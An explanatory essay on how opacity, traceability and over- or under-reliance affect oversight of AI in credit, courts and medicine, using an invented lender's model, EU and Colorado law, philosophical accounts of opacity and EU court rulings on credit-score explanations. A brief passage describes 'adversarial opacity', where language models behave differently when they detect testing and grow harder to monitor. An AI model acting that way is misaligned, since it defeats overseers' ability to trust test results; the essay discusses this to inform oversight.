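# Opacity, output attribution and miscalibrated deployment of AI in high-stakes decisions

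## High-stakes decisions and what those who oversee AI need to know

Lenders, hospitals, benefit offices and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets credit, treatment, public money or a prison sentence. Someone has to check those systems, whether an employee who reviews individual cases, an auditor, a regulator or a judge. Three problems make this harder. They may be unable to find out why a system produced an output (opacity), or to trace the output to its causes and to whoever should answer for it (attribution). An organisation may also rely on a system more, or less, than the evidence of its reliability warrants (miscalibrated deployment).

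### An invented lender and its model

A hypothetical consumer lender has bought a model from a software company. The model takes in an applicant's details and returns one number, the estimated probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). A loan officer sees that number next to the application and decides whether to lend. The lender's policy is to refuse applicants whose estimate is above 25% unless the officer finds a good reason to lend anyway.

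The software company is the developer (called the "provider" in EU law), and the lender, which uses the system in its own decisions, is the deployer. The applicant is the affected person, who has no contract with the developer and may never learn its name. An overseer is anyone charged with checking or correcting the system's use. The lender's overseers are the loan officer, its internal auditors, the financial regulator and, if an applicant sues, a court. A bank that builds its own model is both developer and deployer.

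The lender could have worked from hand-written rules instead, such as "refuse anyone who missed two payments in the past year". Some credit manager chose the number two, and an auditor could ask the manager why. Nobody chooses the numbers in a learned model. The developer collects records of past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates run high for the loans that went bad and low for the others. A very small model of this kind, a logistic regression, might come out as follows:

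z = −2.1 + 0.8m + 2.5d − 0.2y

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here m is the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year, d is the share of income that goes on debt, and y is the number of years in the current job. The second line converts z to a number between 0 and 1. An applicant with two missed payments, 40% of income going on debt and five years in the job has a z of −0.5, which gives 38%, and the lender refuses the loan. With one missed payment the figure would be 21%, and the applicant would normally get the loan. Each missed payment adds 0.8 to z because that value fitted the past loans best, and nobody at the developer can give a further reason.

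The lender's actual model is far bigger. It passes a few hundred inputs through several hundred decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, and no loan officer could work out its answer by hand.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text a fragment at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different text on two runs, whereas the lender's scoring model returns the same figure for the same inputs until someone changes it. The output is also prose, so it has no threshold and there is no obvious way to compare it with what later happened to the loan. The lender could also use the same language model to summarise applications, answer customers' questions and recommend whom to refuse, and an auditor who tested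 the summaries would learn little about the recommendations.

### Which decisions count as high-stakes

A use of AI is high-stakes when it feeds into decisions that can seriously affect a person's life, liberty, health, livelihood or access to essential services. Legislators need a more precise definition, and the European Union and the US state of Colorado have adopted different ones.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few practices, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and sets lighter disclosure duties for things like chatbots and AI-generated images. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which are not trained for a single use. The high-risk class includes AI that is itself a product under EU safety law, or a safety component of one, where that product needs an outside assessment, as some medical devices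 do. It also includes stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, under headings that include biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts.

Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on that list, so the lender's model is high-risk even though a loan officer is involved. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives two similar examples of high-risk systems: a score that only supports a decision on a consumer loan, and a score that a credit agency computes and passes to someone else, who then makes the decision. The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. For language models, the exemption can depend on what the user asks. The Commission would exempt a chatbot that tells a benefits case handler how old an applicant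 is. It treats a chatbot as high-risk if it answers legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies, because those answers materially influence the case handler's decision.

None of the high-risk duties binds the lender or its supplier yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 Parliament and Council adopted an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment, published in the Official Journal on 24 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. In the preamble, the legislators explain that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also list risks that the postponed rules address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency.

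Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply only once its design changes significantly, although developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The cut-off applies by type and model, so if the lender's supplier sells a single copy of its model in November 2027, it can keep selling that model to other lenders without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Credit models need regular refitting on new loans, so whether they remain exempt may depend on whether a refit counts as a significant design change.

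Colorado also began with a "high-risk" category, in a 2024 statute, but dropped it in a replacement that Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI, pending in May, delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires notice and review when the output of an automated system "materially influences" a "consequential decision". These decisions are about a person's access to, eligibility for or terms of education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. A refusal line at 25% clearly meets the "materially influences" test, which requires that the output be more than a trivial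 factor and that it affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

The lender falls under both laws, which differ more in borderline cases. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, an Irish law firm's note on the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, explains that the EU classifies a system mainly by the purpose its developer states in instructions, technical documents and advertising. A system's status is therefore largely settled before anyone uses it. Colorado's test depends on the role the output plays in the decision. On William Fry's reading of the draft guidelines, for example, a system that only sets the price of a loan is not high-risk in the EU. In Colorado, the law covers pricing if the price is high enough to shut the borrower out in practice.

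Colorado's law also avoids the question of what counts as AI. It can cover any technology that computes a score from personal data to guide a decision about someone, whether or not the technology uses machine learning, with exceptions for calculators, simple spreadsheets and similar tools. But its seven domains leave out policing and the criminal courts. The law doesn't cover a tool that advises a judge on the length of a prison sentence, though few decisions have higher stakes, so neither legal category can stand in for "high-stakes" in general.

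### What oversight requires

Oversight is the ability to detect errors, assign responsibility and correct course, so it requires more than formal power. A loan officer who can override the model but cannot tell when to do so provides little oversight.

The Colorado General Assembly defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has the authority to approve, change or override the decision, is trained for the task, considers the relevant primary evidence that is available, and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the categories of input behind it and the principal factors that produced it. Developers do not have to disclose source code or other trade secrets for this.

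That list is sensible for one person handling one file. It covers in less detail where a particular input came from and who is responsible if it is wrong, which the statute leaves to separate rules on records and disclosure. It also omits the needs of auditors and regulators, who may have to judge thousands of decisions together and cannot reopen each one.

Suppose the applicant with the 38% figure complains. The loan officer has to find out whether the figure is wrong, and can start by asking why the system produced it. If missed payments raised the figure, the officer can check them against bank statements. If there is a mistake, the lender needs to know what caused it, which might be a bad record, a flaw in the training data or a botched software update. The lender also needs to know which person or organisation must answer for the mistake, and finding the cause does not always settle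 that. Finally, the lender must decide whether to rely on the model in future for every applicant, for some of them, only as a prompt for a closer look, or not at all.

These questions do not correspond one-to-one with the three parts of oversight. An auditor can detect that a model errs without knowing why, by counting how many borrowers defaulted among those the model gave a 20% chance of default. But a lender that knows its model is unreliable cannot repair it without finding the cause.

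### How the problems come apart

Each of these three problems can occur without the other two, as small changes to the lender example show. They are easy to mistake for one problem because the model's opacity seems to explain why nobody can trace its mistakes or judge its reliability.

Suppose the lender replaced its big model with the short formula above, and the developer kept the formula secret. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) described credit scores as mostly the work of simple statistical techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. The financial industry had a motive to stress the simplicity, since it feared that the AI Act's definition of AI would disrupt ordinary credit scoring, but such techniques are standard in the trade. The loan officer would see "38%" and be unable to find out why, although anyone with the formula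 could explain it in five minutes. This could happen even if the developer still kept a record of the inputs and software version behind each score, the contract settled who answers for errors, and tests on the lender's own borrowers showed that the figures were accurate. Better techniques for explaining complex models would not help this officer, who only needs the developer to disclose four numbers.

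Suppose the lender publishes the model's formula. An applicant's file shows two missed payments, but she insists that there was only one. Anyone can see from the formula that two missed payments give a score of 38% and a refusal, while one would give 21% and a loan. But nobody can find out where the second missed payment came from. A phone company reported to a credit bureau, a data reseller merged the bureau's file with others, and the lender's software overwrote the previous copy every night. The phone company may have misreported, or the reseller may have mixed up two people with the same name. Each firm blames the next, and none kept the earlier versions. The model is transparent and well tested, yet the lender cannot establish the cause of the discrepancy or who should correct it, and the same fault may be in other people's files.

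In the last variation, the formula is public and every record is correct and traceable. The developer fitted the model to people in permanent jobs, for whom a short time with an employer was a fair sign that they would have trouble repaying. The lender then opens a branch in a farming region and uses the same model on seasonal workers. A fruit picker has missed no payments, spends half her income on debt and started her current contract this spring, so y is zero. Her figure is 30%. With five years in the job, it would have been 14%. Suppose that pickers who return every season repay just as reliably as people with five years in a permanent job. Then 14% is the right figure for her too, and the lender is refusing a good customer. The officer can explain the 30% to her line by line, and the manager who approved the model for the new branch is easy to identify. The lender's mistake was using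 the model to decide seasonal workers' loans without first testing it on them. It is unlikely to discover this from its own records, because it turns most of these applicants away and never learns whether they would have repaid.

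## What opacity is and whether it defeats oversight

The lender's short formula was opaque to the loan officer only because its developer kept it secret. Opacity depends on the observer as well as the system, and scholars disagree about how a definition should reflect this. Three cases show how their definitions differ.

The first is a scorecard that its developer keeps secret. It has ten lines, each of which adds or subtracts points for a fact such as a missed payment. The second is a language model whose developer publishes the code and all seven billion parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. The third is a senior underwriter who has read business accounts for thirty years. She turns down a loan because the figures feel wrong to her, but she cannot say what is wrong with them.

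### Burrell's three forms

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems that filter spam, detect card fraud and score borrowers. The first is secrecy, since a company or a state may conceal how its system works. The second, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy, arises because most people cannot read code and so may not understand a system even after full disclosure. The third comes from machine learning and affects experts too, because a model fits patterns across many variables at once, on a scale and in a style that do not match human reasoning.

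Each form of opacity needs its own remedy. Disclosure would immediately remove the scorecard's opacity. It would do far less for the language model, because a programmer can download all seven billion parameters and still have no idea why the model advised the lender to refuse a particular applicant. The underwriter fits none of the three forms, since she is hiding nothing and there is no code to read.

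Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, extend the list to eight sources and suggest remedies for each. Some sources are mundane, such as a bank still running software in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, after everyone who understood it has retired, or a team building a system that each member understands only in part. Mann and colleagues also propose checking first whether someone is concealing the system, and then whether the relevant experts can understand it. That order is sensible for an auditor, because sending a letter to demand the scorecard takes less work than a research project.

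### Definitions from the philosophy of science

Philosophers studying computer simulations asked what opacity is before machine learning was in wide use. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. These are roughly the steps that matter for accepting the result. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person whose nature makes knowing all of them impossible.

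This handles secrecy well. The scorecard is opaque to the loan officer but stops being so if the developer sends it over. The language model seems to be essentially opaque to every human being, and so does the underwriter's brain, even to the underwriter herself. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) makes the general point that many of our own brain processes are inaccessible to us, even where we can track their inputs and outputs.

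Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition is unclear about which steps are relevant and about whether knowing a step means knowing that it exists, what it is for, or that its result is correct. If we divide a computation coarsely, the steps are few enough to know. The language model, for instance, passes text through a few dozen layers, and an engineer can list them and record each one's output. If we divide the computation into single multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every multiplication is relevant. Either way, it is hard to show that the model is opaque in Humphreys's sense, although it plainly should count as opaque.

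Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, tried to repair the definition by treating a computation as a justification, an argument from the inputs to the result. A process is then opaque to someone who lacks access to the argument's steps or cannot survey them all, meaning check them within human limits of time and ability. The idea of surveying comes from a dispute about mathematical proof that followed the use of a computer to prove the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map). The computer worked through more than a thousand configurations, too many for anyone to check by hand.

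The language model clearly fails this test. It performs about 14 billion arithmetic operations for every fragment of text, roughly two per parameter. A person checking one operation a second without sleep would need about 440 years to check a single fragment. However we divide up the computation, nobody can check all of it by hand, so Beisbart's dilemma disappears, as he acknowledges. The underwriter is a harder case because it is not obvious that her hunch is an argument with steps.

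Beisbart also objects that engineers already know they cannot check large computations by hand, and have a literature on what to do instead. More importantly, he argues, someone can check a computation without understanding it. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every step of a simulation. She may still not know which earlier values made a later value large, or what would have happened if one step had gone differently.

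His own account starts from the dictionary definition of opaque as hard to see through or hard to understand. A method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. Understanding includes being able to reason about similar cases in both directions. With the lender's published formula, the loan officer can work out how one fewer missed payment would change an applicant's score, and she can work back from the 25% line to the changes that would have got the applicant a loan.

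One might reply that she could do the same with an opaque model by changing an input and running it again. Beisbart considers this reply for climate simulations and objects that each run is slow and expensive, and that rerunning the model mostly teaches scientists the direction of an effect, when they often need its size. Neither objection applies well to credit scoring, where a rerun takes a fraction of a second and returns an exact figure. If the lender gives its officers a screen for trying changed inputs, the model becomes less opaque to them, at least for one applicant at a time.

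A bigger gap in Beisbart's definition is that it measures difficulty for average scientists who have set up the method and know what model they put into it. To them, the secret scorecard's ten lines of arithmetic are transparent, so the definition doesn't count its secrecy as opacity. That makes sense in science, where the people trying to understand a simulation are often the ones who run it. But the loan officer, the auditor and the court did not build the scorecard. For oversight, opacity must be defined relative to a person, as the degree to which it is hard for that person to know and understand why a system produces its outputs. By this definition, the scorecard is very opaque to the loan officer and not at all opaque to its developer, while the underwriter is opaque to her colleagues and, to a large extent, to herself.

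In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and illiteracy and separates what an expert would need to know into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with the actual data and machine.

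A person can have one of these without the others. Suppose the lender's formula is public, but the lender's files record time in the job in months where the formula expects years. For an applicant with five years in her job, the formula receives 60 instead of 5, and her estimated probability of default falls from 38% to about 0.001%. Nobody could find this mistake by studying the formula. An engineer can read all the code of the published language model and log every number in a run, and still be unable to state the rules that the model learned.

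### Opacity, unpredictability and unreliability

Opacity is different from unpredictability, though it can contribute to it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) lists unpredictability among the effects of opacity, and for users it often is one. But a system can be unpredictable without being opaque. Everybody understands how a lottery drum works, yet nobody can predict which ball will come out. The lender's big model is opaque, but it gives the same score to the same application every time, and an officer who has watched it for a year can often guess the score. Opacity makes prediction harder in unfamiliar cases. The officer can't infer much from salaried applicants about how the model will score a fruit picker, and she can't reason from how the model works because she doesn't understand it.

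Unreliability is also distinct from opacity. The formula that overestimated the fruit picker's risk was transparent to everyone. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) sort systems into four classes by whether people can explain them and whether their outputs are valid, meaning reliable and consistent. There are systems in all four classes. For example, a deep-learning system for diagnosis may be valid and opaque, while a clear, simple model that nobody has properly tested is explainable but what they call "pre-valid".

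### The argument from opacity to failed oversight

The worry about opaque systems is usually stated loosely. In premises, it goes like this:

1. Those who oversee a high-stakes use of AI must be able to detect and contest errors.
2. To detect and contest errors, they must know why outputs arise.
3. Opaque models prevent them from knowing this.
4. So the high-stakes use of opaque models escapes oversight.

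The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

The first premise follows almost directly from the meaning of oversight, but it covers tasks with different requirements. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six governance arrangements on six criteria from political theory. Some criteria require people to follow a system's reasoning, since people affected by a decision must understand what is happening to them before they can meaningfully contest it. Other criteria require only the power to act. A regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works inside, and Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration strongly for its ability to correct or withdraw products, even though it has authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices. The ratings are one person's judgement of six cases, and Rost offers the patterns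 as hypotheses, but the distinction doesn't depend on them. For example, if defaults double among the people a model approved for loans, the financial regulator can suspend the model before anyone can explain why.

So opacity could never defeat all of oversight. It might still defeat the parts that matter most to the applicant the lender refused, and whether it does depends on the second premise.

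### Whether reliability can replace insight

People constantly rely on things they do not understand. Humphreys himself mentions an old dispute about whether the user of a scientific instrument must know how it works to know that it shows something real. According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works.

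Durán and Formanek apply this to computers and call the result computational reliabilism. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. They can draw on four sources of evidence for its reliability: tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its output matches measurements, agreement between differently built models, the track record of similar methods, and expert judgment.

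Goldman's version would be of little use to an overseer, because it requires only that the process be reliable, even if nobody can tell that it is. Durán and Formanek also require reasons, so a researcher who trusts a checking method must be able to defend the method too. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* puts a similar duty on those with a stake in a computational system, who may not simply assume that its results are correct when an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

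Reliabilists, too, require more than a good test score. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them showing people without convictions, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still holds that the network justifies no belief about anyone's criminality, because what counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and nothing in the relevant science supports inferring criminality from the distance between someone's eyes. For Durán, reliability therefore also depends on whether a system's concepts fit established knowledge and whether its results survive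 debate in the wider research community.

Durán thinks the example also counts against transparency. Wu and Zhang could point to the facial features behind each classification, but that would only show how the output came about. Similarly, the 0.8 per missed payment in the lender's formula explains the 38% but isn't evidence that 38% is right. I find this half convincing. An explanation doesn't prove that an output is correct, but it can reveal an error, and Durán grants in a footnote that a defender of explanation might use one to show that the network ignored everything relevant to crime.

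Medicine provides the most familiar examples of trusting something without understanding how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had evidence that the drugs helped, and London argued that theories about mechanisms have often misled medicine where careful trials did not. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021), Durán and Jongsma likewise hold that doctors have reason to trust the outputs of medical AI if it is reliable, even if it isn't transparent.

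The comparison works well for deciding whether to use a system at all, but it is weaker in the lender's case. A drug trial follows everyone who enters it, whereas the lender does not follow the people it refuses. Doctor and patient also want the same thing from aspirin, while an applicant and a lender may want different things from a credit score, and the applicant never agreed to take part.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel apply the reliabilist idea to policy. They want regulators to put validation, the testing of whether outputs are reliable, at the centre of their rules, alongside explanation where it is affordable. They argue that a poor explanation can do harm because it creates an illusion of understanding, and users may then accept advice they would otherwise have checked. They also argue that validation is cheaper and easier to apply at scale, though they give no cost figures. Their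 own example of a flawed credit-scoring system shows a limit of validation. If the system penalises some groups because of biased data and nobody can explain its outputs, they write, the people affected cannot identify or challenge the source of the bias.

### What a track record leaves out

Creel replies to the reliabilists by pointing to artefacts, which are results caused by a fault in the system rather than by anything in the world. Often a result can be checked only by another computation, so a fault can go unnoticed in a successful program for years. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages that were popular and had a good record, and found coding errors that their field had not known about.

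This example is weaker evidence for transparency than it seems, because the scientists found the errors by comparing the outputs of two programs, which is close to one of Durán and Formanek's own sources of evidence. It does show that a good reputation can hide a fault until somebody runs a new kind of check. Insight into the code presumably mattered more afterwards, when the scientists had to work out which package was wrong and repair it.

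Creel's example of risk scores in the criminal courts raises a more serious problem for validation. These scores estimate whether a defendant will offend again, often using the number of earlier arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the score will be skewed. If an auditor then validates the score against later arrests, those arrests will have the same skew, so the score can pass the test because of its fault. To notice this, the auditor has to know where the data came from and how the software uses it. More tests against arrest records would not help.

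Validation also does not show a person who wants to contest a decision whether that decision was wrong. If validation finds that a lender's decisions are right 95% of the time, about 500 out of 10,000 applicants get the wrong answer, but the validation report does not identify them. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to adjust their behaviour to the rules that institutions apply to them and to hold decision-makers to account when something goes wrong. For both, they need to know the rules and the reasons for them. Some legal systems give people a right to such information.

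Vredenburgh asks for much less than a full account of a model's workings. A loan applicant who insists that she missed only one payment needs to learn that the lender counted two and that they weighed heavily against her. She can then produce a bank statement to dispute the count. Seeing the model's seven billion parameters or a certificate of its 95% accuracy would not help her do that.

The second premise is therefore too strong. An auditor can find that a model errs by counting defaults, without an explanation of its decisions. A second underwriter can also find an individual error without one, by deciding the case again from the original documents. But a lender that did this for every file would not need the model. In practice, people who contest a decision need to know which facts affected it and roughly how, and people looking for a hidden fault in the data or code need to know much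 more.

### Interpretable models and the disputed cost in accuracy

Opacity comes in degrees, so an opaque model makes the required knowledge hard to get but seldom impossible. Many developers respond by adding a second program that traces the model's outputs to its inputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against this in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. Any explanation used alongside the black box must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it cannot tell which. An interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow directly, avoids this problem because it serves as its own explanation.

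Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its secrecy seems to have gained the courts very little accuracy. A model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately on data from a Florida county. Rost cites a separate experiment, by Dressel and Farid, in which COMPAS did only marginally better than untrained volunteers.

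Rudin adds that interpretable models can be more accurate in use, because people who can read a model notice its mistakes and fix them. The months-for-years error is the kind of mistake she means. Someone who sees "years in current job: 60" next to a large deduction will probably question it, whereas the same value among several hundred hidden inputs may go unnoticed.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel argue, on the other side, that making a valid but opaque system explainable may reduce its accuracy, delay its release or be very expensive, and that systems which are both valid and explainable are often simple models or confined to low-stakes uses. The second claim fits badly with credit scoring, where simple techniques are standard and the stakes are high. The disagreement is partly about kinds of data. A table of payments and incomes has meaningful columns that a short formula can use, but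 a single pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, and nobody has a similarly short formula for reading X-rays.

Whether an interpretable model can match an opaque one has no general answer, but in many cases a lender can find out by fitting both to its own data and comparing them. If the interpretable model does as well, there is no good case for the opaque one. If it does slightly worse, someone has to decide whether the opaque model's extra accuracy is worth the loss of insight. The lender benefits from that accuracy, but applicants are the ones who have to contest the decisions. The interpretable model must also be simple enough to understand, since, as Mann and colleagues point out, a decision tree becomes opaque once it has enough branches.

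For free text, the lender can sometimes use a language model for only part of the work. It could have the model read an applicant's bank statements and fill in the ten lines of a scorecard, instead of asking it whether to grant the loan. The reading would remain opaque, but the officer could check each entry against the statements, and the decision would follow from arithmetic that the applicant could see. The third premise is therefore true of some tasks, but for others the opacity is a choice by the developer or deployer.

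### The charge of a double standard

A loan underwriter may refuse applications for thirty years on grounds she cannot state, yet few people say that human lending escapes oversight. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues, argues that we should ask no more of machines than we ask of people. We ask a judge to give reasons for a sentence in terms of facts and aims, not to describe the neurons behind it. On this view, demanding a complete trace of an algorithm's inner workings holds it to a standard that no human decision-maker could meet.

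The double-standard argument defeats the demand for a complete trace, but not Vredenburgh's more modest demand, which institutions already make of people. A bank with decent procedures would ask the underwriter to find the figures that troubled her, or ask a colleague to look, rather than rely on her feeling alone. So the argument can also be a reason to expect more from human decision-makers, whose stated reasons may have little to do with how they decided.

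There are also reasons to treat underwriters and credit models differently. Underwriters have different blind spots, so an applicant misjudged by one can try another bank. A popular credit model can make the same mistake about similar applicants at every lender that buys it. People also share enough background that a colleague can guess what an underwriter might have noticed, while some AI systems respond to patterns that, as Mann and colleagues note, mean nothing to humans. Wood and Rebera argue that a machine can take over the functions of a human role but never the responsibility that goes with it.

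A model is sometimes easier to examine than a person. An auditor can run the lender's model on the same file twice, changing only the applicant's address, and see whether the score changes. The auditor can't run this test on the underwriter, who will remember the file.

### Opacity that disclosure does not cure

Burrell's remedies assume that a system stays the same while people study it. In a newer typology, Rost examines when that assumption fails and identifies six kinds of opacity. Disclosure fully resolves only one, the commercial secrecy of a tool such as COMPAS. It partly helps when a regulator has more systems than it can review, or when technical committees turn legal words like "fairness" into engineering standards out of public view.

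Disclosure does not remove the other three kinds of opacity. One arises when overseers have no reliable way to check what they want to know. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but testers cannot show that an AI system lacks an ability, only that it has one. Rost calls the other two *adversarial*, when a system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, and *self-referential*, when the organisation being overseen sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results itself.

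Adversarial opacity is a problem for reliabilists as much as for believers in explanation, because reliabilists treat performance in tests as evidence of performance in use, and under adversarial opacity it may not be. The lender's scoring model doesn't pose this problem, since it does the same arithmetic whether or not anyone is watching. Language models can behave differently when they are being watched, and newer ones are becoming harder to monitor. Self-referential opacity doesn't require advanced technology. If a bank builds its own credit model, tests it and declares it sound, outsiders have little reason to believe the validation report, however simple the model is.

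Wood and Rebera write from the perspective of someone who has to work with a system despite its opacity. They focus on the military but intend their argument to apply to other fields too. They say the default should be not to deploy such a system unless it clearly improves outcomes or saves effort. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their view, a commander may use an opaque system when she would otherwise run out of judgement for the decisions that most need it, provided that neither a more predictable system nor a capable colleague can take over some of the work. She should know roughly how the system can fail, and limit where and for how long it operates.

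The advice is sensible, but it is hardest to follow when people are overworked. An overloaded commander, or a loan officer with eighty files to clear by Friday, has a strong excuse for using the system but little attention left for checking it. Part of Wood and Rebera's answer is that the institution should keep opaque systems away from people who cannot judge their own limits.

They also hope familiarity will help, and compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who learns to read small signs of what the animal is about to do. This kind of skill depends on feedback, which the handler gets by seeing what the animal does next. The loan officer gets feedback only on the loans she granted, so after ten years with the model she may be no better at spotting its mistakes about fruit pickers than she was in her first week.

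## Rights to reasons, disclosure and inspection

Legislators and courts have mostly responded to opacity by requiring those who know about a system to inform those who do not. The recipient may be the person affected by a decision, the deployer, or an auditor or regulator. They need different information, and informing one of them often does little for the others. Each disclosure also addresses only some of the forms of opacity that Burrell distinguished: secrecy, most people's inability to read code, and the mismatch between how learned models work and how people reason.

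### The right to reasons in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. To get the information she needs for this, she can use Article 15(1)(h) to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

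In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Until then, the word "solely" had seemed to exclude scores that one company computes and another uses. In the case before the court, a lender had refused a loan to an applicant to whom SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score because it had not computed it.

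The invented lender runs its model in-house, and a loan officer signs every refusal. If the officers almost always refuse applicants above the 25% line, a court may well find that the score determines the outcome. If they often read the whole file and lend anyway, an applicant may fall outside Article 22 and so have a weaker claim to an explanation. A lender that involves its staff more may therefore owe its applicants less information, even though the model is just as opaque to them.

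### Dun & Bradstreet and the refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her too great a risk. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell her nothing more. It had already sent her a score that showed very good credit and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

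A federal court ruled for CK in October 2019. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing new. She sued again. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency owed her the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

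In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must cover what the agency did in her case, not just how credit scoring works in general. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

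The Court also held that an organisation cannot meet this duty by sending someone a complex formula or a description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. The ruling therefore addresses Burrell's second form of opacity as well as secrecy. If a company had sent CK a few thousand lines of code, it would have withheld nothing from her, but she still would not have known why she could not have a phone.

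For profiling like this, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They are easy to produce for the lender's short formula. For example, with one missed payment instead of two, the applicant's 38% would have been 21%.

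CK had good reason to doubt what the agency told her. The Court noted that she can check her own data under the general right of access, and it required the agency to explain why "equal weighting" produced a good score when the operator had received a bad one. But it did not grant her the list of other people's scores, which the expert would have given her. Without something like that list, she cannot test whether an explanation is true and has to rely on a data protection authority or a court to do so.

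If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

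This procedure is slow, and few people would persist with it over a phone contract. More than five years passed between the federal court's ruling and the Court of Justice's judgment, and even then CK did not have her explanation. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court only interprets the law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court.

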